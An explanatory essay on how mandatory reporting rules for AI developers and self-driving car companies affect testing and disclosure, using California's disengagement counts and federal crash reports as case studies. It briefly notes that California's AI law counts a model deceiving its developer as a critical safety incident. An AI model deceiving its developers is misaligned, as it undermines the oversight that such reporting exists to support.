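# How mandatory reporting requirements shape what AI developers test and disclose

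## What a reporting duty asks for and who chooses the tests

A reporting duty is a legal requirement to give a public body, or the public, specified information about failures, incidents or test results. American agencies have long collected such reports on aircraft incidents, vehicle defects and bad reactions to vaccines. More recently, lawmakers have put similar duties on AI developers through the European Union's AI Act of 2024, California's SB 53 of 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which reached its final form in 2026. The two state laws concern frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, which legislators usually define by the amount of computing used to train them.

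Officials who receive the reports want to know how often a system fails and how badly, but they rarely run it themselves. The developer runs it and decides where and how hard to test it, and when to stop. Any figure the agency receives therefore depends on both the quality of the system and the developer's choices about testing. When the figure improves after a law takes effect, either may have changed, and officials can't tell which from the figure alone.

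### The parts of a duty

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, lists four things that a reporting system has to settle: which events count, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) instead divides the duty into an addressee, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence for not reporting. Half of the twenty jurisdictions it covers had no duty to report serious AI incidents, and the rest had gaps in at least one of these four elements.

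Neither list includes exposure, meaning how much the system ran, such as miles driven, test runs or user sessions. Without it, a car that fails ten times in 1,000 miles has the same failure count as one that fails ten times in a million miles. A fuller list would cover who reports, the trigger and its deadline, the content, any exposure figure, who sees the report, and the penalty for not filing it.

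The trigger, the event or condition that makes a report compulsory, is probably the most important part of a reporting duty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the triggers in the new statutes. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires that harm has already happened, while California's definition of a critical safety incident also includes certain cases of a model deceiving its developer before any harm occurs.

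The wording of a reporting form can affect what companies disclose. The European Commission's template has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define the term. Sidhu and colleagues point out that one company could enter the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped.

Journalists, researchers and rivals can check a report only if it is public. Confidentiality can still be useful, though. NASA runs a confidential system for aviation safety reports, on the theory that people will otherwise keep quiet. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades governance arrangements partly on whether officials have published any record since 2024 of receiving or handling a specific AI incident. This is a useful check because a reporting channel can exist for years without receiving a report.

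Penalties do little if nobody can spot a missing report. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with vaccine reaction reporting, even where the law requires it.

Exposure is harder to measure for a chatbot than for a car. The natural measure would be the number of users or queries, which developers have tended not to publish. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that Bommasani and colleagues draw on, 14 developers averaged 15% for disclosure about downstream impact, the area that covers how people use a model. No other area had a lower average. The score predates SB 53, so practice may have changed since.

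### Three kinds of report

Some reporting duties require developers to report failure counts, meaning the number of failures of a defined kind that occur in testing over a given period. The standard example is California's count of disengagements in self-driving tests. A disengagement occurs when a test car's automated driving switches off, or the safety driver takes over, because of a failure or for safety. Developers influence failure counts mostly by choosing which tests to run.

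Other duties require a report only when an incident meets the legal definition. Bommasani and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a company bears reporting costs only when something goes wrong. The drawback is that a year without reports is hard to interpret. The product may have been safe, or the company may have failed to notice an incident, or it may have noticed one and decided that it fell just outside the definition.

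Another kind of reporting duty requires developers to disclose the results of their evaluations, good or bad. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The developer still designs the tests. Bommasani and colleagues worry that readers will take published evaluations as assurances of safety. When outsiders run the tests, they want developers to disclose how long the testers had with the model, how deep their access was and whether the developer paid them. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of testing for such capabilities, treats a result as an estimate of the lower bound of what AI systems can do. If so, a low score is as consistent with a weak test as with a harmless model.

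### The same car on different roads

Suppose a car fails 0.1 times per 1,000 miles on freeways and 2 times per 1,000 miles in cities. The developer drives 100,000 test miles a year. It splits them evenly between freeways and cities in the first year, then drives 90% of them on freeways in the second, without changing the car.

| | Year 1 miles | Year 1 failures | Year 2 miles | Year 2 failures | Failures per 1,000 miles |
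|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 50,000 | 5 | 90,000 | 9 | 0.1 in both years |
| City | 50,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 20 | 2 in both years |
| All roads | 100,000 | 105 | 100,000 | 29 | 1.05, then 0.29 |

The overall rate is the average of the two road rates, weighted by the test mix (the shares of easy and hard conditions among the tests). In the first year that gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.05, and in the second 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29. The reported rate fell by 72% only because the developer tested a different mix of cases, which is called a selection effect.

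The effect is large enough to hide a real decline. If the car had failed twice as often on every road in the second year, the reported rate would be 0.58, still well below where it started. The effect can also hide an honest developer's progress. A company that halves its failure rate on both kinds of road but increases city driving to 90% of its testing would report 0.905, which looks like hardly any improvement.

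The figures are invented. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) found real rates of about 0.1 to 0.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles among four companies. Cities may not even be the harder case. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises an earlier analysis that found automated cars less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways. The arithmetic only requires that the two rates differ. It also applies to AI models, with plain requests in place of freeways and red-teaming (people or programs trying to make a system fail or cause harm) in place of cities.

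Reporting rates by condition would reveal the shift, because the freeway and city rates stay the same while the total falls. An agency could also apply one fixed mix, such as half freeway and half city, to every company's road rates in every year, and the car above would then score 1.05 both times. To do this, the agency needs both the miles driven and the failures for each condition. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* describes California's reports as giving the location of each disengagement but the mileage per car and per month.

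Even the better table has two weaknesses. The categories are coarse, so a developer can move its tests from downtown to quiet suburbs and still report them as "city". And a developer that runs few tests in a hard condition gets only a rough estimate of the failure rate there. Chance alone moves a count by roughly its square root, so the uncertainty is about 10% for the first year's 100 city failures and about 22% for the second year's 20.

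### What a developer can do about the figure

A developer who wants a better number, or just fewer reports to file, has several options.

- Improve the system. This is what the lawmaker hoped for.
- Change the test mix, as above. This need not be a trick. A company that plans to sell trucks for freeways has good reason to test on freeways.
- Test less. If the agency looks at counts, halving the mileage halves the bad news, while the rate per mile stays where it was. With rare behaviour the effect is stronger. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a developer who makes 100 runs has about a 10% chance of ever seeing it, and one who makes 5,000 runs has a chance above 99%.
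- Test where the duty does not reach. If the law covers public roads in one state, there are private tracks, simulators and other states. If it covers released models, there is the time before release.
- Classify events narrowly. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) the company uses "disengagement" for any exit from automated driving, and notes that some California rules use the word only for certain safety-relevant ones. The same drive can thus produce two honest counts. For AI incidents Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many, and whoever fills in the form will have to pick an answer.
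- Look less closely. A developer can only report what it notices.

Looking less closely is the hardest of these to catch, and it matters most for AI models. Elicitation is the effort (prompting, tools, fine-tuning) that testers spend on bringing out a model's full ability, and a developer who spends less of it will find less. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that assessing certain hazards requires eliciting dangerous capabilities, and that developers often discover unexpected ones only after deployment. A developer may test thinly to save effort, because it tried and failed in a young science, or to avoid finding out, and the published score would be the same in each case. After release, the number of incidents a company records also depends partly on how easily people can report them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services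 in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company that made it awkward for users and staff to complain would record fewer.

Two adages from the 1970s describe the general pattern. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) attributes the popular version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, to Strathern. Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), holds that the more social decisions depend on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor.

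These are warnings about what tends to happen, and they don't establish that any particular developer has done it.

A reporting duty can also lead developers to look harder for problems and fix more of them. A company has to detect an event before it can report it, so one that never had monitors may build them to collect the data the law requires. Once engineers have a written record of a fault, leaving it unfixed becomes risky because the company could face a bigger failure later, with damage to its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues argue this and add that where companies disclose their safety measures and others verify them, a company that lags behind stands out, so competition could become a "race to the top". They also suggest exempting developers from some mandatory reporting if they do enough testing before release and publish a summary. That would reward testing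 directly, although much would depend on who decides how much is enough.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wrote that organisations by default have an incentive to report mainly good results, because an organisation that admits an incident suffers the consequences, while everyone benefits from the lesson. But they were writing about voluntary sharing. A legal penalty makes silence risky too, at least where somebody might find out. Bommasani and colleagues think that reporting works best where the reporter and the regulator both want to know about the risk, or where the law protects those who report.

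### Telling the responses apart

A rise or fall in the number of reported failures is weak evidence that a system has become more dangerous or safer. If a reporting duty makes a company install better monitors, reports will go up at first because the company detects more failures.

Better evidence starts with a record of how much testing was done under each condition. If the system improved, its failure rate should fall within each condition, provided the test mix and the definition of failure stay the same. If only the mix changed, the rates within conditions stay flat. A drop in total testing is visible in the number of miles or runs, but detecting a move outside the law's reach also requires figures for testing elsewhere. For AI evaluations, the equivalent is a record of effort, such as the number of attempts per task, the tools that testers gave the model and whether its safeguards (refusal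 training, filters and monitors that limit harmful use) were on.

Detecting narrow classification and weak monitoring requires a second source of incident data that the developer doesn't control. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests public support for independent incident databases to cross-check industry reports. If outside records of harm hold steady, a fall in company reports probably means that the definition of an incident or the monitoring has changed, while a rise probably means that the company is looking harder. But these databases depend heavily on press coverage and public submissions, so they will miss incidents that never became public. Brundage and colleagues noted that a developer's published incidents show that it finds and admits some of them, but that showing the list is complete takes some further mechanism.

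Fixes also provide evidence. About the best evidence from a single company is a report followed by a recall, a software change or a new safeguard, and then by fewer failures of that kind.

Even then, the law may not have caused the improvement. Campbell's paper starts from the problem that often nobody can tell whether a reform had any effect, because so much else is changing at the same time. The problem is acute in AI, where models improve from one release to the next with or without a statute. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a group the duty did not cover, such as developers below the threshold, a state that legislated later, or a kind of failure that nobody had to report. If that group improved just as much, the duty probably did little.

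## California's count of self-driving disengagements

From 2014 until 2026, California required companies to count the failures of their self-driving test cars. The requirement lasted long enough for most of the responses described above to be at least alleged, but the count was poorly designed to show whether companies had changed their testing because of it.

### What the rule required

The state legislature allowed automated test cars on public roads in 2012 and left the detailed rules to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV's testing rules took effect on 16 September 2014, according to the history note in the California Code of Regulations, title 13, § 227.00. At first, every test car needed a driver at the wheel. In 2018, the department added permits for testing without a driver and for deployment, which covers commercial services such as robotaxis.

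The reporting rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure in the technology is detected or when safe operation "requires" the test driver to switch the system off and take immediate control. For a car with nobody at the wheel, a deactivation counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. Test drivers take over for many reasons, some of them trivial, so under this wording each company had to decide which takeovers were required for safety.

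Companies reported once a year, by 1 January, on the twelve months to 30 November. For each disengagement they gave:

- the type of road, from a list running from interstate to parking facility
- whether a driver was in the car
- who or what ended the automated driving: the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger
- the facts behind it, such as weather, roadworks or a collision, in language a non-technical person could follow.

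They also gave the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month, but without dividing them by type of road.

A new entrant's first report covered the period from the date of its permit to November of the following year, so a company that got its permit in January 2018 did not have to report until January 2020.

The count left out a lot of driving. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) lists the exclusions: simulation, private roads, testing in other states, and any system below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, including driver aids such as Tesla's Autopilot. Companies also didn't have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, so a car left the count at about the time it started carrying paying passengers. This exclusion hardly mattered in the early years, when nobody had such a permit, but it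 mattered a great deal by 2025. Waymo, the Google spin-off that runs the state's main robotaxi service, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators. All companies together logged a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

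### What the companies reported

Google's cars had 341 disengagements in more than 400,000 miles in the 2015 reporting year. The next year, under the name Waymo, the cars had 124 in 635,868 miles, and the rate fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per 1,000 miles. Nine companies drove in autonomous mode in California that year, and Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, calculated from their combined disengagements that a self-driving car had failed about every three hours.

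Bosch, the German parts supplier, drove three cars for 983 miles and reported 1,442 of the 2,578 disengagements, or 56% of the state's total on 0.15% of its miles. Without Bosch, the statewide rate falls from 3.9 to 1.7 per 1,000 miles. Smith, a law professor whom Harris interviewed, thought that firms with few miles and many disengagements were probably letting engineers take a local car out now and then to collect data for a specific project. Bosch fits that description, and its figure is of very little use for predicting how a finished Bosch system would drive.

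Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* lists the 2016 counts company by company. Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, a 2020 article for The Verge, does the same for many of the 2019 reports. A selection:

| Year | Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Waymo | 635,868 | 124 | 0.2 |
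| 2016 | BMW | 638 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 2016 | Cruise | 10,015 | 284 | 28 |
| 2016 | Mercedes-Benz | 673 | 336 | 499 |
| 2016 | Bosch | 983 | 1,442 | 1,467 |
| 2019 | Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 0.055 |
| 2019 | Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | 0.076 |
| 2019 | Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 0.082 |
| 2019 | Zoox | 67,000 | 36 | 0.54 |
| 2019 | Aurora | 13,429 | 142 | 10.6 |
| 2019 | Lyft | 42,930 | 1,666 | 38.8 |

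The gap between the best and worst companies remained large. In 2019, Lyft's disengagement rate was about 700 times Baidu's. In 2020, Waymo drove 29,945 miles per disengagement and Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, drove 28,520, according to *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). Apple drove 145, with 130 disengagements in 18,805 miles (Gurman and Welch, 2021).

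Total test mileage grew from about 500,000 miles in the 2017 reporting year to 2.05 million in 2018 (California DMV, 2019) and 2.88 million in 2019 (California DMV, 2020). In the year to November 2025, it exceeded 9 million miles, nearly half of them with no driver in the car.

Some of the differences near the top of the ranking were too small to be meaningful. Cruise's 68 disengagements have a chance error of about eight either way, or 12%, which is larger than the gap between Cruise and Waymo in 2019. Baidu ranked first that year with six disengagements, where the chance error is about 40%. But luck can't explain Baidu's one-year improvement, which The Robot Report put at 8,697% and said had "raised some eyebrows".

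### How each company counted

The definition gave companies a lot of discretion over which takeovers to report. Harris found that Waymo's drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year, but the company reported only 124 disengagements for 2016. After each takeover, Waymo simulated what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened, and reported the event only if the car would have done something unsafe. Waymo calculated that the car would have hit something in nine of the 124 cases, compared with 13 cases the year before.

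I think this was a fair reading of a rule that covered only takeovers required for safety. But Waymo owned the simulator and decided what counted as unsafe. A rival with an identical car that reported every takeover would have looked dozens of times worse.

Many other companies gave unclear explanations. Fenwick (2020), a law firm writing from the industry's side, reviewed the 2019 reports and found that several operators used the undefined phrase "perception discrepancy" for a failure to detect an object correctly. Toyota's research institute labelled almost every disengagement "Safety Driver proactive disengagement". Others reported "planned" disengagements, which might mean that engineers had deliberately caused a fault to test the car's response, or that the software was so immature that they expected it to fail. Pony.ai, a Chinese-American startup, described each event in detail, so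 the rule did allow useful explanations.

Apple's record is hard to interpret for the same reason. Its cars averaged about one mile per disengagement in 2018 and 118 in 2019, while its test mileage fell from 79,745 to 7,544. The change could reflect a hundredfold improvement in the car, easier routes, or a decision to stop reporting trivial takeovers.

Tesla reported no disengagements for 2015 and 182 for 2016. Nearly all of the 182 happened in four cars over one long weekend in October. Harris wrote that this was possibly during the filming of a promotional video. For 2019, Tesla reported a single 12.2-mile demonstration run with no disengagements.

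### Did the count reward easy miles?

In 2020, Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor whom Harris had interviewed, told The Verge that comparisons between companies were "worse than meaningless" because they created perverse incentives. He said he could look good by registering in California and never testing, and even better by driving "a ton of easy freeway miles" there and doing his real testing somewhere else. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reproduces the remark.

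The companies made similar complaints that February, when the 2019 figures came out. Waymo tweeted that the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do. Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, had written in January that it was a "myth" that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use. Chris Urmson, who ran the startup Aurora and had earlier led Google's self-driving team, wrote in *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* (2020) that rates on an empty highway were not comparable to those in dense urban areas.

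These critics had a stake in the metric, and at least one had previously viewed it more favorably. Waymo (2019) had announced a 50% fall in its disengagement rate and told readers that the reports helped the state understand "how well a self-driving car is doing its job". Its rate was still improving when it turned against the metric a year later, although Baidu had just overtaken it. Cruise's miles per disengagement had more than doubled in 2019, so a bad year does not explain Vogt's criticism.

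Fenwick also argued that the reports influenced where and how companies tested. It said managers would avoid a safe test that needed many disengagements, even if it was the quickest way to improve the software, because the test would make their company look less ready than its competitors. The firm thought the reports discouraged simulation too, because a company with few road miles would look unprepared. It also passed on a complaint that some companies had made their routes easier over time to appear to be making progress, but it didn't name those companies or say who had complained.

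Urmson also told Claims Journal that judging companies by the rate gave their drivers an "odd incentive", and that they would feel pressure and hesitate to "engage". He may have meant that they would hesitate to switch the system on in a difficult spot, or to step in when it struggled. Either would lower the count, but the first would remove hard moments from testing and the second could cause a crash. Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, argued in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019) that the metric pushed companies towards things that might be unsafe. A driver might, for example, wait a second longer before taking over. Templeton thought the state should measure how safely companies tested, since a prototype that fails often does no harm if its driver catches every failure.

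The people quoted here gave testimony or reasoned from incentives, and none of them measured a company moving its tests to easier roads because of the reports. The statistical studies described earlier estimated disengagement rates at four companies and compared streets with freeways, but neither result helps explain why a company drove where it did. Testing the charge would require annual mileage by type of road, which the reports didn't contain. For example, 112 of Waymo's 124 disengagements in 2016 happened on local streets, which could mean that streets were harder or that Waymo did most of its driving there.

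The companies' descriptions of their routes are evidence against the crudest version of the charge, that they chose easy roads to lower their published rates. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, and Zoox did most of its testing in the city's downtown. Aurora's rate fell only slightly between 2018 and 2019, from 11.5 to 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles, but by its own account its cars met about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians per mile. If so, Aurora made its testing harder and its published rate barely improved. It also cut its road driving and ran more than 735,000 simulated tests a day, the opposite of what Fenwick's argument would predict. These accounts come from companies that had a reason to defend their results, but a company that cared only about its published rate would be unlikely to have chosen downtown San Francisco.

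The evidence that companies tested where the rule didn't apply is a bit better, though their reasons are unclear. Honda and Volkswagen held California permits in 2016 but drove no autonomous miles on the state's public roads, preferring private courses or other states. Uber ended its San Francisco pilot rather than apply for a permit and went to Arizona and Pennsylvania, where it didn't have to report disengagements. By early 2020 Waymo had 153 cars registered in California and an estimated 600 around Phoenix. Claims Journal reported that Arizona and Florida had become testing hubs partly because they had no disclosure requirements, but it gave no data on how much that mattered. Uber objected to the permit as a whole, not only to its reporting requirement, and Waymo had a passenger service to run in Phoenix. Test mileage in California still rose nearly twentyfold between 2017 and 2025, so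 the reports didn't drive the industry out of the state.

### What the public got from it

The DMV never endorsed ranking companies by their disengagements. In 2019 it warned that the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another" or to support broad conclusions about the technology, and it was still giving much the same warning in February 2026. Its spokesman, Martin Greenstein, explained in 2020 that permit holders had different goals and tested in different places and conditions. Journalists still ranked the companies every year, largely because they had no other measure to use.

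That scarcity is also the best argument for the reports. Claims Journal called them the American public's only standardized measure of the technology. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, which campaigns for stricter rules on self-driving cars, said in 2017 that they were the only way for people to find out what happens "when companies use public roads as their laboratories". The federal government had invited companies to publish safety reports voluntarily, but Hawkins found these to be little more than marketing.

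The reported mileage was arguably more informative than the disengagements. It showed that Cruise went from under five autonomous miles in June 2015 to over 2,000 in September 2016, and that Tesla drove 12.2 autonomous miles on California's public roads in 2019, the year it had originally planned to finish a fully self-driving car. Tesla responded that it learned from data gathered by its customers' cars around the world. Without the report, readers would have had no mileage figure to weigh against that explanation.

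Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomy, found some of the companies' objections valid and others "disingenuous", because the companies did not explain the circumstances of each disengagement. His criticism is fair, since a company that thought the rate misleading without context could have published that context, including its miles by type of road. Smith wanted detailed summaries of testing for the same reason, but in early 2020 Hawkins could not find a company that had released one.

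It is less clear that the count helped the DMV regulate. The Assembly paper describes action against two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, and neither case began with a disengagement report. Pony.ai lost its driverless permit after a car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Cruise lost its driverless permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet and the company allegedly misrepresented the crash. Both had reported low disengagement rates, 0.15 per 1,000 miles for Pony.ai in 2019 and about 0.035 for Cruise in 2020. These cases suggest that a low rate in supervised testing was of little use to the department in predicting later failures. But two cases can't establish that the rate was worthless as a warning, and by 2023 Cruise was running a far larger service without drivers.

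The count also did not include robotaxis stopping in the road, the problem that most annoyed San Francisco. Officials there complained in January 2023 that cars were blocking traffic for minutes to hours. The DMV learned about such incidents from social media and the news.

### The rules of April 2026

The DMV published draft rules in August 2024 and began the formal process in April 2025. After a round of public comments, it decided to drop disengagement reports. The *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that commenters wanted to avoid burdensome "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations", and that the department agreed a narrower trigger would give it a better view of real safety problems. That passage doesn't mention easy miles. The final rules were approved on 28 April 2026.

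The account below draws on the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the new text for testing permits, and the Assembly paper, which also covers deployment.

| Measure | What triggers a report | Permits covered | Start under testing permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver; deployment | 120 days after the effective date |
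| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in a travel lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it | Driverless testing; deployment | 120 days after the effective date |
| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or higher | Both kinds of testing | 120 days after the effective date |
| Miles driven | None; the company reports every month | Testing and deployment | 120 days after the effective date |
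| Notices of noncompliance | A police officer sees an alleged traffic violation | Testing and deployment | 1 July 2026 |

Companies with any type of permit must also send the DMV their federal crash reports. If the 120 days ran from the date of approval, the monthly duties began on 26 August 2026, and most reports on the first full month are due in mid-October. It is too early to look for any effect on testing.

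Several changes address old complaints. A company must now report every system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations" of what would have happened, which rules out the filter that Waymo described in 2016. It must give the time of each failure and its coordinates to four decimal places (roughly ten metres), instead of a label such as "street". If it has no failures to report for a month, it must say so, which lets the DMV distinguish a month without failures from a missing report. The reporting requirement also continues into deployment, where most of the driving now takes place.

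The braking rule requires the least judgement, because instruments record speed and deceleration and test drivers don't have to decide what safety required. The Assembly paper connects the rule to rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. It also connects the rule to a federal investigation of Cruise for braking too hard, which closed after a software recall.

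A police officer decides whether to write a notice of noncompliance, so these reports start with someone outside the company. The company still handles much of the paperwork. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer has marked it for priority review. The regulation requires a copy to go straight to the DMV only when the officer issues the notice without stopping the car. According to the Assembly paper, the notices carry no specified penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV would do with one.

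The department has gained other powers that may matter more than the new counts. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it seldom did. In 2023, when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews, it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Now it can order a company to reduce its fleet, hours or operating area, and lift the order once the company shows it has fixed the problem. It can also respond to a credible complaint, including one posted online, by asking the manufacturer to identify every incident of the same type. This lets it check the monthly reports against events that other people noticed.

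### Incentives that remain

The rule's oldest gap remains, because companies must report miles for each car and each permit but not for each type of road. The DMV can now map every failure precisely, but it does not know how much driving took place on the surrounding streets. A company that moves more of its testing to easier roads can therefore appear to have improved its technology.

The new triggers are also open to interpretation. The old definition covered any takeover needed for safety, even if nothing had broken, while the new one depends on a "malfunction", which includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". If a car's sensors and software all run normally but it chooses a bad moment to turn left and the driver takes over, one company might call that degraded performance, while another might call it a poor decision by a working system and leave it out.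 Test drivers also remain under pressure, because the reporting rule still centres on the moment when a driver takes over.

Immobilizations have a similar problem, because the definition covers only a car that somebody must retrieve or drive. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The Assembly paper offers the blackout as an example of what the new reports should capture, but it also notes that the cars ultimately completed their trips, so many of those stops might not count. The reporting form adds to the confusion because it lists a command from a remote assistant, who advises the car without driving it, as one way to get a stopped car moving.

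Whether hard braking is reported depends partly on the road's speed limit. Many city streets have limits below 35 mph, so a car that repeatedly brakes sharply for pedestrians may generate no reports, while one on a faster road generates several. Engineers could also tune a car to brake just under the reporting threshold, which would be an improvement if it had been braking hard unnecessarily but dangerous if it had good reason to.

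The new regulations also require a minimum test mileage, which the disengagement count never did. A light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before its maker can apply for deployment, and a heavy truck must complete 500,000 at each stage, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company that wants to sell rides can no longer look good by registering and never testing, the strategy Smith had joked about. At Aurora's 2019 pace of 13,429 autonomous miles a year, the first 50,000 would take almost four years, however many simulations the company ran.

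But companies can reach a mileage target fastest on roads where little happens. The permit system partly limits this. A company must declare the conditions its car is designed for, and it needs a modified permit to add a new type of road, a new area or different hours. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, modifications bring further mileage requirements. Miles driven in easy conditions should therefore mainly help a company qualify to drive in similar conditions. Within a declared area, though, a mile on a quiet avenue before dawn may well count as much as a mile past a school at dismissal time.

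The new rules also let truck makers use miles driven in other states to qualify, which the old count excluded. Only 100,000 of the 500,000 miles required at each stage have to be in California. A manufacturer applying for a driverless permit may submit a summary of its testing elsewhere if the conditions are comparable, but the summary has to include its miles, system failures, crashes and hard braking.

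## US crash reports for automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle defects and recalls, has required reports of crashes involving automated driving since summer 2021. Companies must report only crashes, whereas California's disengagement count covered failures in testing. The federal requirement applies nationwide and covers both test cars and cars the public has bought.

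### Who reports, and when

NHTSA issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) under its existing power to demand information from companies, so it did not need a new statute. It served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Only companies on the agency's list have to report. By May 2026 the list had 106 names, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice seeking renewed approval for the reports.

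The order distinguishes two kinds of technology. Driver assistance (Level 2 on the industry's scale) steers and controls speed while the driver stays fully attentive. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) is meant to do all the driving, at least in some conditions, and prototypes count even with a safety driver aboard. For both kinds, a crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A crash can therefore be reportable even if the system handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact.

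NHTSA originally required companies to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and gives them five days.

| Deadline | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | The same, plus any crash after which a vehicle is towed |
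| The 15th of the following month | Nothing | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

The 2025 amendment stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that led only to a tow. It also ended the monthly report from companies with nothing to report, so a missing report now looks the same as a month without crashes. California tightened its reporting requirements in 2026. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the federal order but objected that the new version did little about underreporting.

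The requirement's survival had been in doubt. Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, citing Reuters, described a transition-team document that recommended repeal and called the data collection "excessive". Tesla "despises" the requirement, according to Reuters' sources.

The order now runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. Under federal law, though, nobody has to answer an agency's request for information unless it carries a valid approval number from the White House budget office. The last three-year approval dated from March 2023. In March 2026 NHTSA still called the collection "currently approved", but by May it was asking for a "reinstatement", which suggests the approval had lapsed. Companies kept reporting, and the public files include crashes from September 2026.

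### Easy miles and free takeovers

Requiring reports of crashes gives safety drivers a better incentive than counting disengagements did, because a takeover doesn't trigger a report and can prevent a crash that would. Engineers can also repeat a test they expect the car to fail without having to report it, as long as there is no crash.

Driving on easy roads still lowers the number of reported crashes. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI and then edited, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi reports in the automated-driving file by autumn 2026. The median speed before impact was 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway, because Tesla kept the service to slow streets. Crashes from Tesla's faster test driving in the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, are in the driver-assistance file instead, including a 53 mph highway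 crash in Philadelphia.

Tesla presumably files those test cars under driver assistance because they have steering wheels and human drivers. The choice looks debatable, since NHTSA counts a prototype of an automated system as automated driving "regardless of the presence of a safety operator". It also affects the count, because a driver-assistance crash that causes only minor damage needs no report.

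A reporting rule triggered by crashes also misses dangerous driving that doesn't cause one. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to require reports of near-misses, citing the burden on companies. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) recounts that in July the agency warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars obstructing police and other first responders. In October it opened a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes in that case, and the petitioner's evidence was three links to video footage. These cases show that the agency has sources other than crash reports, but those sources depend on someone being there to notice the problem.

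### Crash counts without mileage

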